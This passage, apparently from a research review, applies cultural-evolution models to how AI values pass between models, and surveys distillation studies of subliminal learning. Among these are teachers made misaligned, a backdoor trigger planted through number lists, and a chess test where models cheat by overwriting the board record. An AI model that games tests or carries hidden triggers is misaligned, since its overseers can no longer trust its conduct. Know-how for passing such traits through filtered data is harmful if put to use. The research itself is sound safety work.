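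These results depend on the assumption that traits that are harmful now will be useful later. Sano and Takezawa (2025), in *Maladaptive cultural evolution through oblique transmission*, model more varied traits, most of which can stay harmful even after conditions change. They argue that vertical transmission can quickly spread useful traits where selection against harmful ones is strong. This seems relevant to AI values, since a habit of concealing mistakes is unlikely to become desirable when conditions change.

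Ram and colleagues' learners have only one variant at a time. *Memory, innovation and vertical learning* simulates 200 individuals who can each remember up to 500 variants and whose children may inherit the whole collection. Vertical learning did harm when conditions changed more than about twice per generation, partly because individuals sometimes chose badly from large inherited collections that contained many poor variants. It helped when conditions were more stable, and it helped most at intermediate rates of change, because families kept variants that suited past conditions until those conditions returned. The benefit was especially large when most attempts to invent a new variant failed.

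A language model is more like these learners than like ones that can hold only A or B, because pretraining enables it to express many conflicting attitudes. Its successor may inherit a tendency that the older model almost never displayed, and that tendency may become common once users or developers ask for something different.

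## Mathematical models of one teacher for many and many teachers for one

A developer can use one base model in thousands of products, or train one model on the judgements of thousands of people. Aoki and colleagues used variants of the Moran model to test the conventional view that culture changes quickly under a single teacher and slowly when each learner follows the whole group. Their results support this view only in part.

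They defined the long-run rate of change as

R = Nuπ₁

Here N is the number of members, u is the number of innovations each member makes per generation, and π₁ is the probability that an innovation starting with one member reaches fixation (everyone eventually has it). If newcomers copy a random member, π₁ is 1/N, or 0.04 in a group of 25, about the size of a hunter-gatherer band. A larger group produces more innovations, but each is less likely to reach fixation, so R equals u whatever the group's size.

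### When everyone copies one teacher

In the teacher model, every newcomer copies the current teacher. A random member other than the newcomer then dies. If the teacher dies, a random survivor becomes the new teacher.

Suppose everyone in a group of N = 25 has variant B until one member invents A. If the inventor is the teacher, A eventually spreads to everyone with probability (N+1)/(2N), or 0.52. If anyone else invents it, the probability is 1/(2N), or 0.02. The difference arises before the first teacher dies. A teacher with A passes it to every newcomer, and by the time the teacher dies, A has spread on average to 52 per cent of the group. If the teacher has B, nobody copies A, and its average share falls from 4 to 2 per cent over the same period. The next teacher is chosen at random from the survivors, and at that point A's chance of spreading to everyone equals its share of the group.

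If all members innovate equally often, the teacher makes one innovation in 25. The average chance of fixation is then (1/25 × 0.52) + (24/25 × 0.02), which is 0.04, exactly as under random copying. A single teacher therefore leaves the long-run rate of change where it was. The rate rises only if teachers innovate more than others. With u_t for the teacher's innovation rate and u_n for everyone else's,

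R = [u_t(N+1) + u_n(N-1)]/2N

If u_n is 1, R rises from 1 to 1.52 when the teacher innovates twice as often, and to 5.68 when the teacher innovates ten times as often. Aoki and colleagues doubted that human teachers always innovate more. Teachers may know more and have more outside contacts, but other people may be more willing to experiment.

The received view is right that a teacher makes successful innovations spread faster, but it is wrong about how often innovations succeed. Successful innovations reach everyone in about four generations if the teacher starts them and five if someone else does, compared with 24 under random copying.

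These calculations assume that A and B do equally well. Seki and Ihara (2012), in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission*, dropped that assumption. In their model, either a member dies and a newcomer replaces them, or a member abandons a variant. The newcomer or the remaining member then learns a variant from somebody else. They gave each innovation a random advantage or disadvantage and compared a group of 25 who copied one another with a group of 25 who had a teacher.

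When innovations were usually harder to keep than the old variant, their chance of fixation was on average 2.9 per cent with a teacher and 2.4 per cent without one. When they were usually easier to keep, the chance was only 5.7 per cent with a teacher, against 22.5 per cent without. With a teacher, fixation depends heavily on whether the teacher happens to have the innovation, so how easy it is to keep matters less. Seki and Ihara suggest that this could help a group to preserve demanding skills, such as decorating a tool that works just as well undecorated. In AI, it could help to preserve a habit of careful checking that would otherwise disappear from individual products because it takes time, but it could equally preserve a developer's mistake.

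### How much variety one teacher leaves

Population geneticists use the effective population size to measure how quickly chance removes variety from a group. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) defines it as the size of an idealised population in which chance has the same effect as in the real one. In the idealised population, each generation completely replaces the last, and every newcomer copies a random member of the previous generation. A population of N members loses an average of 1/N of its variety per generation, or 4 per cent if N is 25.

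Variety shrinks much faster under a single teacher. Aoki and colleagues calculated that a large group keeps a fraction exp(-(2-√2)), or about 0.557, of its variety each generation. Setting this equal to 1-1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective size, gives an Nₑ of about 2.26. This value doesn't depend on the number of pupils, so a million pupils with one teacher lose variety as fast as an idealised group of two or three people.

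Deffner and colleagues get an even lower effective size when generations don't overlap. It then equals the number of role models, so it is 10 if a thousand people learn from ten teachers, and 1 if they all learn from one. The effective size is higher in the Moran model because some members who learned from earlier teachers are still alive when the current teacher dies, and one of them may become the next teacher.

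### When learners copy the majority

In Aoki and colleagues' conformist model, each newcomer observes several members and adopts the variant that most of them have. If there is a tie, the newcomer chooses at random. The newcomer also has a 0.1 per cent chance of adopting the minority variant for each observed member who has it.

If one member of 25 has A and each newcomer observes four members, a newcomer has a 16 per cent chance of observing the member with A, and adopts A in only one in a thousand of those cases. At each step, A is about 260 times more likely to disappear than to gain a second member. The probability that A eventually spreads to every member (fixation) is about one in 7.4 million. If newcomers observe five members, two members with A can no longer produce a tie, and the probability falls to about one in 60 billion.

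With four observed members and one innovation per person per generation, the whole group would adopt something new about once in 296,000 generations. Aoki and colleagues warn against treating such numbers as realistic, since their rule is stricter than the ones researchers usually assume. Deffner and colleagues use a milder rule, in which a variant's chance of being copied is proportional to its frequency raised to a power θ (theta). When θ is 1.5, about 0.8 per cent of learners copy a variant that 4 per cent of the group has, compared with 0.016 per cent under the strict rule.

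In their conformist model, Aoki and colleagues let many separate traits arise, and learners invented some and copied others imperfectly. Each conformist had very few traits, and the whole group had fewer than it would under random copying. A trait that one member had was seldom present in another, because conformists don't copy what only one or two people do. This contradicts the received view, since archaeologists would expect the members of such a group to be much alike.

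This result depends on how one measures similarity. Aoki and colleagues' measure ignores traits that both people lack, and everyone in this group lacks almost all traits. In Deffner and colleagues' model, each person has exactly one variant of a single trait, and there conformity does reduce diversity. The effective population size falls at first but returns to about N once nearly everyone agrees, so it is a poor guide to diversity here. For AI systems, a question that forces a choice between two opinions resembles Deffner and colleagues' setup, while a count of unusual quirks would be closer to Aoki and colleagues' measure. The same conformist population could therefore look uniform in an opinion survey and varied in a search for quirks.

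### One source behind many AI systems

A base model used in many products resembles the single teacher. Most new tendencies probably start in the base model, because its developer revises it on purpose, while a habit that arises in one product may never reach the base model. One-to-many transmission should therefore speed up long-run change more reliably in AI than among stone-tool makers.

Having one teacher for many models should also leave little variety in their values. If a developer switches all its products to a new model on the same day, the generations don't overlap and the effective population size is 1. Letting customers keep the old version for a while would preserve some variety.

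A brief shortage of sources can reduce variety long afterward. Deffner and colleagues give the example of a population of 1,000 that shrank to 10 people ten generations ago and then recovered, but whose effective size is still only about 92. If one learner in ten invents something new, they expect about 41 variants in that population, compared with 223 in one that has always had 500 members. An AI industry that once rebuilt its products from a handful of base models might likewise stay unusually uniform for several model generations.

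A written set of principles can also act as a single teacher. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers against a list of principles, and the developer uses those judgements in training. Changing one sentence could affect every model trained with the list. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and may impose a narrow set of values. Unlike with the teacher in the mathematical model, the developer decides when to replace the list, and language models may interpret the same sentence differently.

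In distillation, one teacher model can have many students. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that teachers' value preferences passed to all three student models tested, although the training examples contained no opinion questions. But students don't always copy a teacher's values as faithfully as the equations assume. In *Imprinting* (2026), teachers from the Qwen3-32B family that avoided or accepted harm shifted three student models in the expected directions, but the teacher's attitude to harm made little difference with Granite-4.1-8B.

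### Averaging people's ratings or taking a vote

As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes, developers who use human raters in post-training commonly pool the raters' judgements and use them to fit a reward model, a program that predicts people's ratings. This is many-to-one transmission, but it works like conformity only if the developer or the training method favours the majority.

Suppose three people rate how offensive an answer is on a scale from 1 to 5, and choose 2, 2 and 5. The majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so the third person affects the average but not the vote. The table shows how often a view would determine an answer's label if the developer picked raters at random and each held one of two views.

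| Raters with the view | Labels, if the developer keeps every rating | Labels, by majority of three | Labels, by majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |

Under majority voting, a new moral view would have almost no effect on training while few raters held it, but a large effect once more than half did. If the developer kept or averaged all the ratings, the view's influence would grow in proportion to its support. The prediction of extreme resistance to innovation therefore applies to voting but not to averaging. Averaging can still make models more alike, because every model trained on the average learns the same compromise.

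Later training can turn an average into something like a vote. If 60 per cent of raters prefer answer X to answer Y, a standard reward model scores X higher by the logarithm of 0.6/0.4. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting version. If the starting version gave both answers equally often, and training fully achieves its aim, the model gives X with probability

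0.6^θ/(0.6^θ + 0.4^θ)

where θ is 1 divided by the weight of the penalty. This is Deffner and colleagues' equation for conformity, without their term for innovation. At θ = 1, the model gives X 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. At θ = 10, it gives X 98 per cent of the time. Weakening the penalty thus makes the model more conformist, even when the reward model reflects every rater.

*Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found a comparable concentration in models' answers to survey questions. In 56.8 per cent of its cases from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion questions, no option had more than 60 per cent support, but a model asked directly tended to put too much probability on one option. The finding doesn't establish that reward training causes this concentration.

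Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions about gender. About three people on average rated each answer, and they disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases. The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the results. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time.

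| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | -0.242 |
| Average rating | -0.229 |
| Majority rating | -0.158 |
| One person's rating | -0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | -0.039 |

Averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, while majority voting was only slightly better than using one person's rating. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly partly because they were so rare, which left few examples. The experiment measured toxicity, not how closely each model matched its minority raters, so it tests the predictions about voting only indirectly.

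It did show that the choice of raters matters. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives' raised scores for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white rather than Black participants' ratings raised them by 0.046. Conservatives and older adults were underrepresented in the sample, so pooling everyone's ratings would give these groups too little weight. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly.

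### Several teachers for one student model

Developers increasingly train a student model with several teachers. Often each teacher covers a different subject, as in a secondary school, rather than all of them exerting collective pressure, as a community does on a child. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers, with each prompt going to exactly one of them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for reasoning and tool use and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the developers that combine specialists through multi-teacher distillation.

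When each teacher covers a different subject, the safety teacher may be almost the only source of a student's values. Replacing that teacher could quickly change the student's conduct, however many other teachers the student had. Anthropologists expect many-to-one transmission to produce slow change, but that would require several teachers to teach the same subject.

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) studied how much each teacher contributes. They trained three teachers from the same starting model, one each for mathematics, programming and following instructions. The student generated answers, and the teacher for the relevant subject guided it by comparing the two models' probabilities for each token. The student's average test score rose from 25.67 to 28.05. Separate students, each taught by one teacher, averaged 31.55 in their own subjects.

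The main problem was that the subjects received unequal shares of the training. Instruction-following made up 20.3 per cent of the prompts but only 0.99 per cent of the training tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other subjects. The chance that two randomly chosen tokens had the same teacher was about 49 per cent, roughly what one would expect from two teachers with equal shares instead of three. Gao and colleagues gave the subjects equal weight, then shifted training toward those where the student still lagged and updated the comparisons more often, after which the score rose to 31.24.

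These tests measured ability, but response length could matter for values too. A refusal may take one sentence and a mathematical solution several pages. A safety teacher could therefore have little influence even if it handled a fifth of the prompts.

Gao and colleagues also tried averaging the three teachers' log-probabilities wherever they roughly agreed. This lowered the student's score by 0.83 points, perhaps because it removed useful specialist knowledge. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) uses a method closer to a vote. For each token the student writes, the method separates the teachers that assign it a higher probability than the student does from those that assign it a lower one, then selects a teacher from the larger group. The paper found that teachers in the majority were more reliable guides, though again for performance and not for values.

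A developer can also mix examples from several teachers in one training set. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes student models trained on lists of numbers, some from a teacher that preferred a particular animal and the rest from an unbiased teacher. The students' preference for the animal grew with the share of lists from the biased teacher. This looks more like averaging than voting, but the unbiased teacher had no competing preference to pass on.

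Rival preferences may not simply average out. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave a single teacher several traits and found that the traits competed in the students. Traits that were barely visible after training on a small set of examples became easier to detect with a larger set.

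## What a student model takes from its teacher in distillation experiments

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can acquire a tendency from text in which neither people nor other models can find any trace of it. They named this effect subliminal learning. The study was released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. The effect matters for vertical transmission because developers who train a successor on an older model's outputs usually try to control what the successor learns by choosing which outputs to keep.

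### A liking for owls, passed on through numbers

The researchers made the teacher and the student from the same language model. They told the teacher, in its context, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then gave it a few numbers and asked it to continue the list. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) reused this procedure, giving three to eight numbers at a time and asking for up to ten more.

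Cloud and colleagues discarded any answer that broke a strict format, leaving only lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the original model without the owl instruction, to imitate these lists. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways. They repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the *Nature* paper, reports that students trained on a teacher's lists of numbers named its favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time. Control students, whose teacher had no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12 per cent of the time. Both groups trained on numbers, so that training alone cannot explain the difference. Teachers that wrote computer code instead of numbers also passed on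 their preferences.

The teacher's preference for owls came only from text in its context, but distillation made the preference lasting by putting it in the student's weights.

This may make it harder for a developer to limit carry-over by filtering old transcripts. If agents pick up a habit from one another during use, even transcripts unrelated to the habit might pass some of it on. The effect would probably be weaker than in the experiment, since few working agents have a context devoted to a single preference.

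### A teacher that gives harmful answers

To study a more worrying trait, the researchers needed a misaligned teacher, meaning one that acts against what its developers and users want. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learned only to write insecure code and then endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Bad medical or financial advice can have a similar effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the change to the erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

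Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code and had it write lists of numbers. They checked the format and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining lists still gave unethical and dangerous answers to unrelated questions. In another version, the teacher solved math problems step by step, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. The students again became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

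Distillation can make a student less safe even if the teacher has no bad habits, so without a comparison to well-behaved teachers, this damage could be mistaken for something the student inherited. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made several families of students more likely to comply with harmful requests.

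### Did the filters miss something?

In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the researchers had failed to remove material related to the teacher's traits. Her objection is more plausible for code and written reasoning, which have more room for such material, than for short lists of numbers. But numbers have associations too, and the researchers could remove only the associations they thought of.

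Cloud and colleagues had looked for such hints by reading many examples, and found no sign of the traits. Language models could not reliably classify the examples either, even after seeing labelled samples. Cloud told Scientific American that the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones came with a trait. These failures might only mean that the detectors were poor. Stronger evidence that the hints were absent comes from students with a different base model. They did not reliably acquire the preferences, although a meaningful reference to owls should have influenced them too.

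Askin and colleagues trained a student without using any text written by the teacher. They took 2,000 mathematics problems with their reference solutions and trained the student to match the probabilities that a misaligned teacher assigned to each possible next token. The student then gave harmful answers to 21.8 per cent of test questions, compared with about 6.7 per cent for the original model. The teacher could not have hidden a hint in the solutions, because it had not written them. But its probabilities contain more information than text, so this experiment doesn't settle what was in Cloud and colleagues' numbers.

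### Skills, triggers and cheating at chess

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether tendencies more complicated than a professed love of owls, which a short instruction can produce, can pass from teacher to student in the same hidden way. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which it did with 97.6 per cent accuracy. The teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated requests, from which the researchers had removed anything about spelling or counting letters.

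Training a student on these answers raised its score on counting letters from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6 per cent, and the most effective written instruction raised the original model's score only to 29.8 per cent. The student reached 59.8 per cent when the researchers trained only the attention weights of both models, which govern how much each token depends on earlier ones.

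A new skill was harder to pass on. The teacher learned an arbitrary mathematical function that turns four whole numbers into four others and could not have been in any model's pretraining text. The teacher's answers accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs. The student's accounted for 38 per cent, somewhat more than the 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. With two other functions, students did slightly worse than the formula. When the student imitated the teacher's text instead of its probabilities, it learned to answer with four numbers but did not learn the function.

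The researchers also planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. They trained teachers to answer in French if a prompt included a woman's name, and in English otherwise. After a woman's name, the teachers answered in French 95.5 per cent of the time, and students trained on their number lists did so 23.5 per cent of the time. The students never answered in French after a man's name. Their rate after a woman's name ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent across three runs, and the effect almost disappeared when training could change all the main layers instead of only the attention weights. In a separate run, a student that saw only text needed 50 times as many lists and ended training with a rate of 8.5 per cent.

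Even a weak version of this effect makes inherited values harder to test for. A tester who never used a woman's name would conclude that the student had inherited nothing.

The last experiment comes closest to testing a value, because it measures what the model does. In a chess test called ctfish, an agent can beat its opponent only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. The researchers steered a teacher toward cheating by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations. It tried to cheat in nearly every game and won 90.6 per cent of them.

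Students trained on 100,000 of the cheating teacher's number lists attempted to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games and won 43.2 per cent. The original model attempted to cheat in 10.9 per cent, and students of unsteered teachers, or of teachers steered in random directions, in at most 7.3 per cent. Each student's rate is based on only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher attempted to cheat in at least 50 per cent.

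These students therefore acquired slightly more than half of the teacher's extra tendency to cheat. If each later model started from the original weights, learned only from its predecessor's number lists, and again acquired about half, roughly an eighth would remain after three generations. This inheritance would be much less stable than the mathematical models of vertical transmission suggest. If a developer instead copied the cheating student's weights, the next model would start with all of that student's tendency to cheat.

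### Learning from text, from probabilities and from corrections

Askin and colleagues compared three ways for a student to learn from a misaligned teacher. In the first, the student learns to imitate the teacher's text, using the same per-token loss as in pretraining. Most earlier studies of subliminal learning used this method.

In the second method, the student still trains on the teacher's text, but it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each step. If the teacher gives a token probability p and the student gives it q, the penalty at that step is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible tokens. So the student learns how likely the teacher was to produce each token, as well as which one it produced.

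In the third, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given each token. The penalty for a token is log(q/p), where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a 40 per cent chance and the teacher gives it 10 per cent, the penalty is about 1.39, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 80 per cent, the penalty is about -0.69, and training makes it more likely.

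The researchers made the teachers by training models on 4,100 harmful answers from a single combination of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). They then trained the students on the teachers' answers to 240 general prompts on other subjects, after removing answers that another AI model rated below 60 out of 100 for safety and helpfulness. In the final test, an answer counted as harmful if it scored below 30 but still made sense. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers.

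| Model | Teacher | Student that imitates text | Student that matches probabilities | Student that the teacher corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 38.9% |

Some of the teachers' answers may have been slightly bad without falling below the threshold, so the text itself could explain part of the transfer to students in the first two columns. It can't easily explain the transfer in the last column, since those students saw none of the teacher's text. Removing the students' harmful answers before each update, which discarded 15 to 20 per cent of their answers, hardly changed the rates. This suggests that the teacher wasn't merely encouraging harmful answers the students already gave occasionally.

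Developers should therefore expect a new model to acquire some of an older model's values even if they use the older model only to correct the new one token by token.

The second method also let the researchers use one model to write the text and another to supply the probabilities. When a misaligned medical tutor supplied the probabilities, students gave harmful answers on four tests 52.8 per cent of the time if the tutor had also written the text, and 51.7 per cent if a misaligned summariser of sports news had written it. When the summariser supplied the probabilities for the tutor's text, the rate fell to 12.8 per cent. In this kind of training, the student's behaviour depends much more on the model that supplies the probabilities than on the one that writes the text.

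The subject of the examples still affected how much students took from their teacher. Llama students trained on answers to general prompts gave harmful answers 57.6 per cent of the time on one set of tests. Those trained on answers to mathematics problems did so 25.6 per cent of the time, even though they had more than six times as many examples. This suggests that DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models may have taken more of R1's values from the general examples than from the far more numerous worked solutions. However, those models have a different base model from R1, which could change the result.

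### Whether a good teacher can repair a student

Askin and colleagues also reversed the experiment by giving misaligned students a well-behaved teacher. All three training methods brought the students close to the original model's rate of harmful answers. On one set of tests, the rate fell from 75.3 to 0.4 per cent for Llama students and from 70.1 to 0.6 per cent for Qwen students.

The students had become misaligned by imitating harmful examples. The researchers then trained them to match the low probabilities that the good teacher assigned to 800 of those examples. The rates still fell to 3.3 per cent for Llama and 0.4 per cent for Qwen.

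The repair was almost complete, although harmful tendencies had passed only partially. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. The good teacher was also the original model from which they had made the student, so the repair only had to restore conduct that the student had recently lost. Giving good values to a model that never had them might be much harder.

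Other attempts at repair have been less successful. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* describes models trained to side with American Democrats or Republicans. Training them again to imitate an even mixture of opinions made them roughly neutral. When the second round instead used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, also evenly mixed, the models stayed close to the side they had first been trained to take. How easily a developer can remove a value may therefore depend on the training method.

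### Ordinary distillation and openly stated opinions

Developers distil models from a teacher's answers to useful questions much more often than from lists of random numbers. *Imprinting* used such answers and measured how closely students matched their teachers' values. The researchers used 22 scenarios to make one Qwen3-32B teacher cautious about harming people and another reckless. Both then answered science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version could solve.

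In new scenarios, the cautious teacher avoided harm 56.3 per cent of the time and the reckless one 24.9 per cent, a gap of 31.4 points. The gap between the two teachers' students was 27.7 points for students built on Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 points for those built on IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, or about 88 and 75 per cent of the gap between the teachers. However, Granite students showed little difference when the two teachers were versions of Mistral-Small.

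The students did not acquire a general attitude to safety. Their compliance with harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's, perhaps because the two Qwen teachers barely differed on that measure. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) makes the broader point that a student can match its teacher on one measure but not on others.

In *Imprinting*, corrections were less effective than text, the opposite of what Askin and colleagues found. When the teachers only scored the students' own answers, the gap was 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. The students in *Imprinting* had different base models from their teachers and trained on knowledge questions, and either difference might explain why the results disagree.

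The teachers' attitude to harm was not visible in these science answers, just as a love of owls is not visible in a list of numbers. The opinion experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* are a better comparison for values that anyone can read in the training text. Their training examples were answers to American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. The researchers reworded each training question 25 times and varied the share of answers that took each side. The opinions came from people, but a teacher model could have stated them just as openly.

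As the training mixture went from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic, the models' agreement with Democrats rose from 0 to 99 per cent, counting only answers that matched one of the parties. Openly stated opinions can therefore pass almost completely from teacher to student, at least on questions that the training covers. On other questions, the models shifted in the same direction but less.

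When the models answered questions covered in training without reasoning first, they also took the majority's side more often than the training examples did. Their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data when they reasoned before answering. The exaggerated majority in the direct answers resembles the conformist copying that voting among raters produces, even though the training text still included the minority's answers.

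Visible biases can pass between models too. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes how social biases in model-written examples can spread to the models trained on them, and sometimes grow. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher produced stereotypes in response to 10.5 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 per cent for ordinary instruction-trained models, but the distilled models leaked less private information in several tests. Such a comparison shows that distilled models behave differently, but showing that the teacher was responsible would require a second teacher with different values.

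### Planted traits and real ones

Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits. The French trigger and the chess cheating are more complex, but Dubiński and colleagues claim to show only that such transfer can happen, not that it is common. Nobody in these experiments planted a value such as fairness, which a model has to weigh against other aims and apply differently from case to case.

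The planted traits were also unusually strong. A model that cheats in nearly every game gives its students a more consistent signal than one that cheats occasionally. Real models have many weak tendencies. Dong and colleagues found that several traits compete in a student, which suggests that some of these tendencies would be hard to detect after distillation. But commercial training sets are larger and more varied than the experimental ones, and may contain text related to the trait. Dubiński and colleagues expect that this could strengthen transfer, but they did not test it.

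Most of the students shared their teacher's base model, so the results apply most directly to a company that trains several models from one set of weights, as DeepSeek did with V3 and R1. They are less certain to apply when a company distils a competitor's model into its own.

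## Experiments on why hidden traits pass and between which models

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why it matters whether a student shares its teacher's base model. Researchers still disagree about how hidden traits pass between language models and whether a shared base model is necessary.

### What a shared starting point guarantees

In the theorem, a teacher and a student start from identical weights. The teacher takes one small training step that strengthens a trait, and the student then takes one small step toward reproducing the teacher's outputs on some other data. If both steps are small enough, the student's step cannot weaken the trait, whatever the other data are.

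Let d be the direction of the teacher's step and ε its size. The matrix J records how much each output on the unrelated data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, the usual training method, its weights change by

Δ = ηεJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the student's step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's direction is

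d·Δ = ηε‖Jd‖²

The right-hand side contains a squared length, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step did not change its outputs on the unrelated data. Since d is the direction that most quickly reduces the teacher's error on the trait, the student's error on the trait also falls or stays the same.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The strength of its trait is a + b, and its output on unrelated data is 2a - b. Training raises both of the teacher's weights to 0.1, so its unrelated output becomes 0.1. A student that learns only to match that output might move a to 0.02 and b to -0.01. Its b has moved away from the teacher's, but its trait has still risen by 0.01. A student that started with a at 0.3 and b at 0.1 would have an unrelated output of 0.5. It would have to lower that output to match the teacher, and the same procedure would weaken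 its trait by 0.04.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the first step. A teacher that has moved further from the starting weights gives the student a clearer signal at first, but over many steps the student may recover a smaller share of what the teacher learned.

### Learning to read digits from random noise

Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times and tracked it throughout training. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra, meaningless outputs. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match its three extra outputs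 on images of random noise.

The student never trained on a digit or a label, but it identified 55.3 per cent of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. This is possible because all 13 outputs depend on the same inner layers. Learning digits changed those layers in the teacher, which also changed its extra outputs. When the student learned to imitate the extra outputs, its own inner layers changed in a related way.

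At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the one that would most improve its digit recognition. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78 per cent of steps. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, their average alignment was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each update, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1 per cent. A very small bias towards digit recognition, repeated over some 300 steps, had therefore produced nearly all of the effect.

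*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the number of extra outputs limits how much can pass to the student. The limit is much looser for a student that matches a language model's probabilities, because there are tens of thousands of possible tokens.

### A fixed direction in the model's activity

The digit network is far simpler than a language model, and researchers have proposed several accounts of what a language model learns from a teacher's number lists. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the model mainly learns a steering vector. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model toward some behaviour when researchers add it to the activations.

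Blank and colleagues recorded a teacher's average activations under an instruction, such as one to love cats, and subtracted its average activations under a neutral instruction to get the teacher's vector. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, students trained on the teacher's number lists acquired almost none of the preference. When they dropped the instruction and added the vector instead, students acquired the preference.

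The evidence from the students is less complete. Training gave each student a vector similar to the teacher's, but undoing that change removed only somewhat more than half of the preference. Blank and colleagues accept that the vector does not explain the whole effect.

Their account does help predict which traits will pass. They tested 16 animals. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector never made the Qwen model name the animal as its favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to students. Students also learned random vectors, which gave them no recognisable trait, so a student may inherit a change in its internal activity that has no visible effect on its values.

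### Small pushes that add up

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, focus on how the change builds up during training. They give each training example a preference gap, which is its log probability under the biased instruction minus its average log probability under neutral instructions. If an instruction to love owls makes a list of numbers twice as likely, the gap is log 2, or about 0.69. A teacher with that instruction writes more of the lists that the instruction makes more likely, so the average gap is positive, although individual lists can have a negative gap.

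A single example has little effect. An example's gap correlated with the shift it caused in one training step at only 0.05 to 0.27. The researchers then sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated with its student's total shift at 0.77 to 0.85. Some of this increase probably comes from averaging, which reduces noise.

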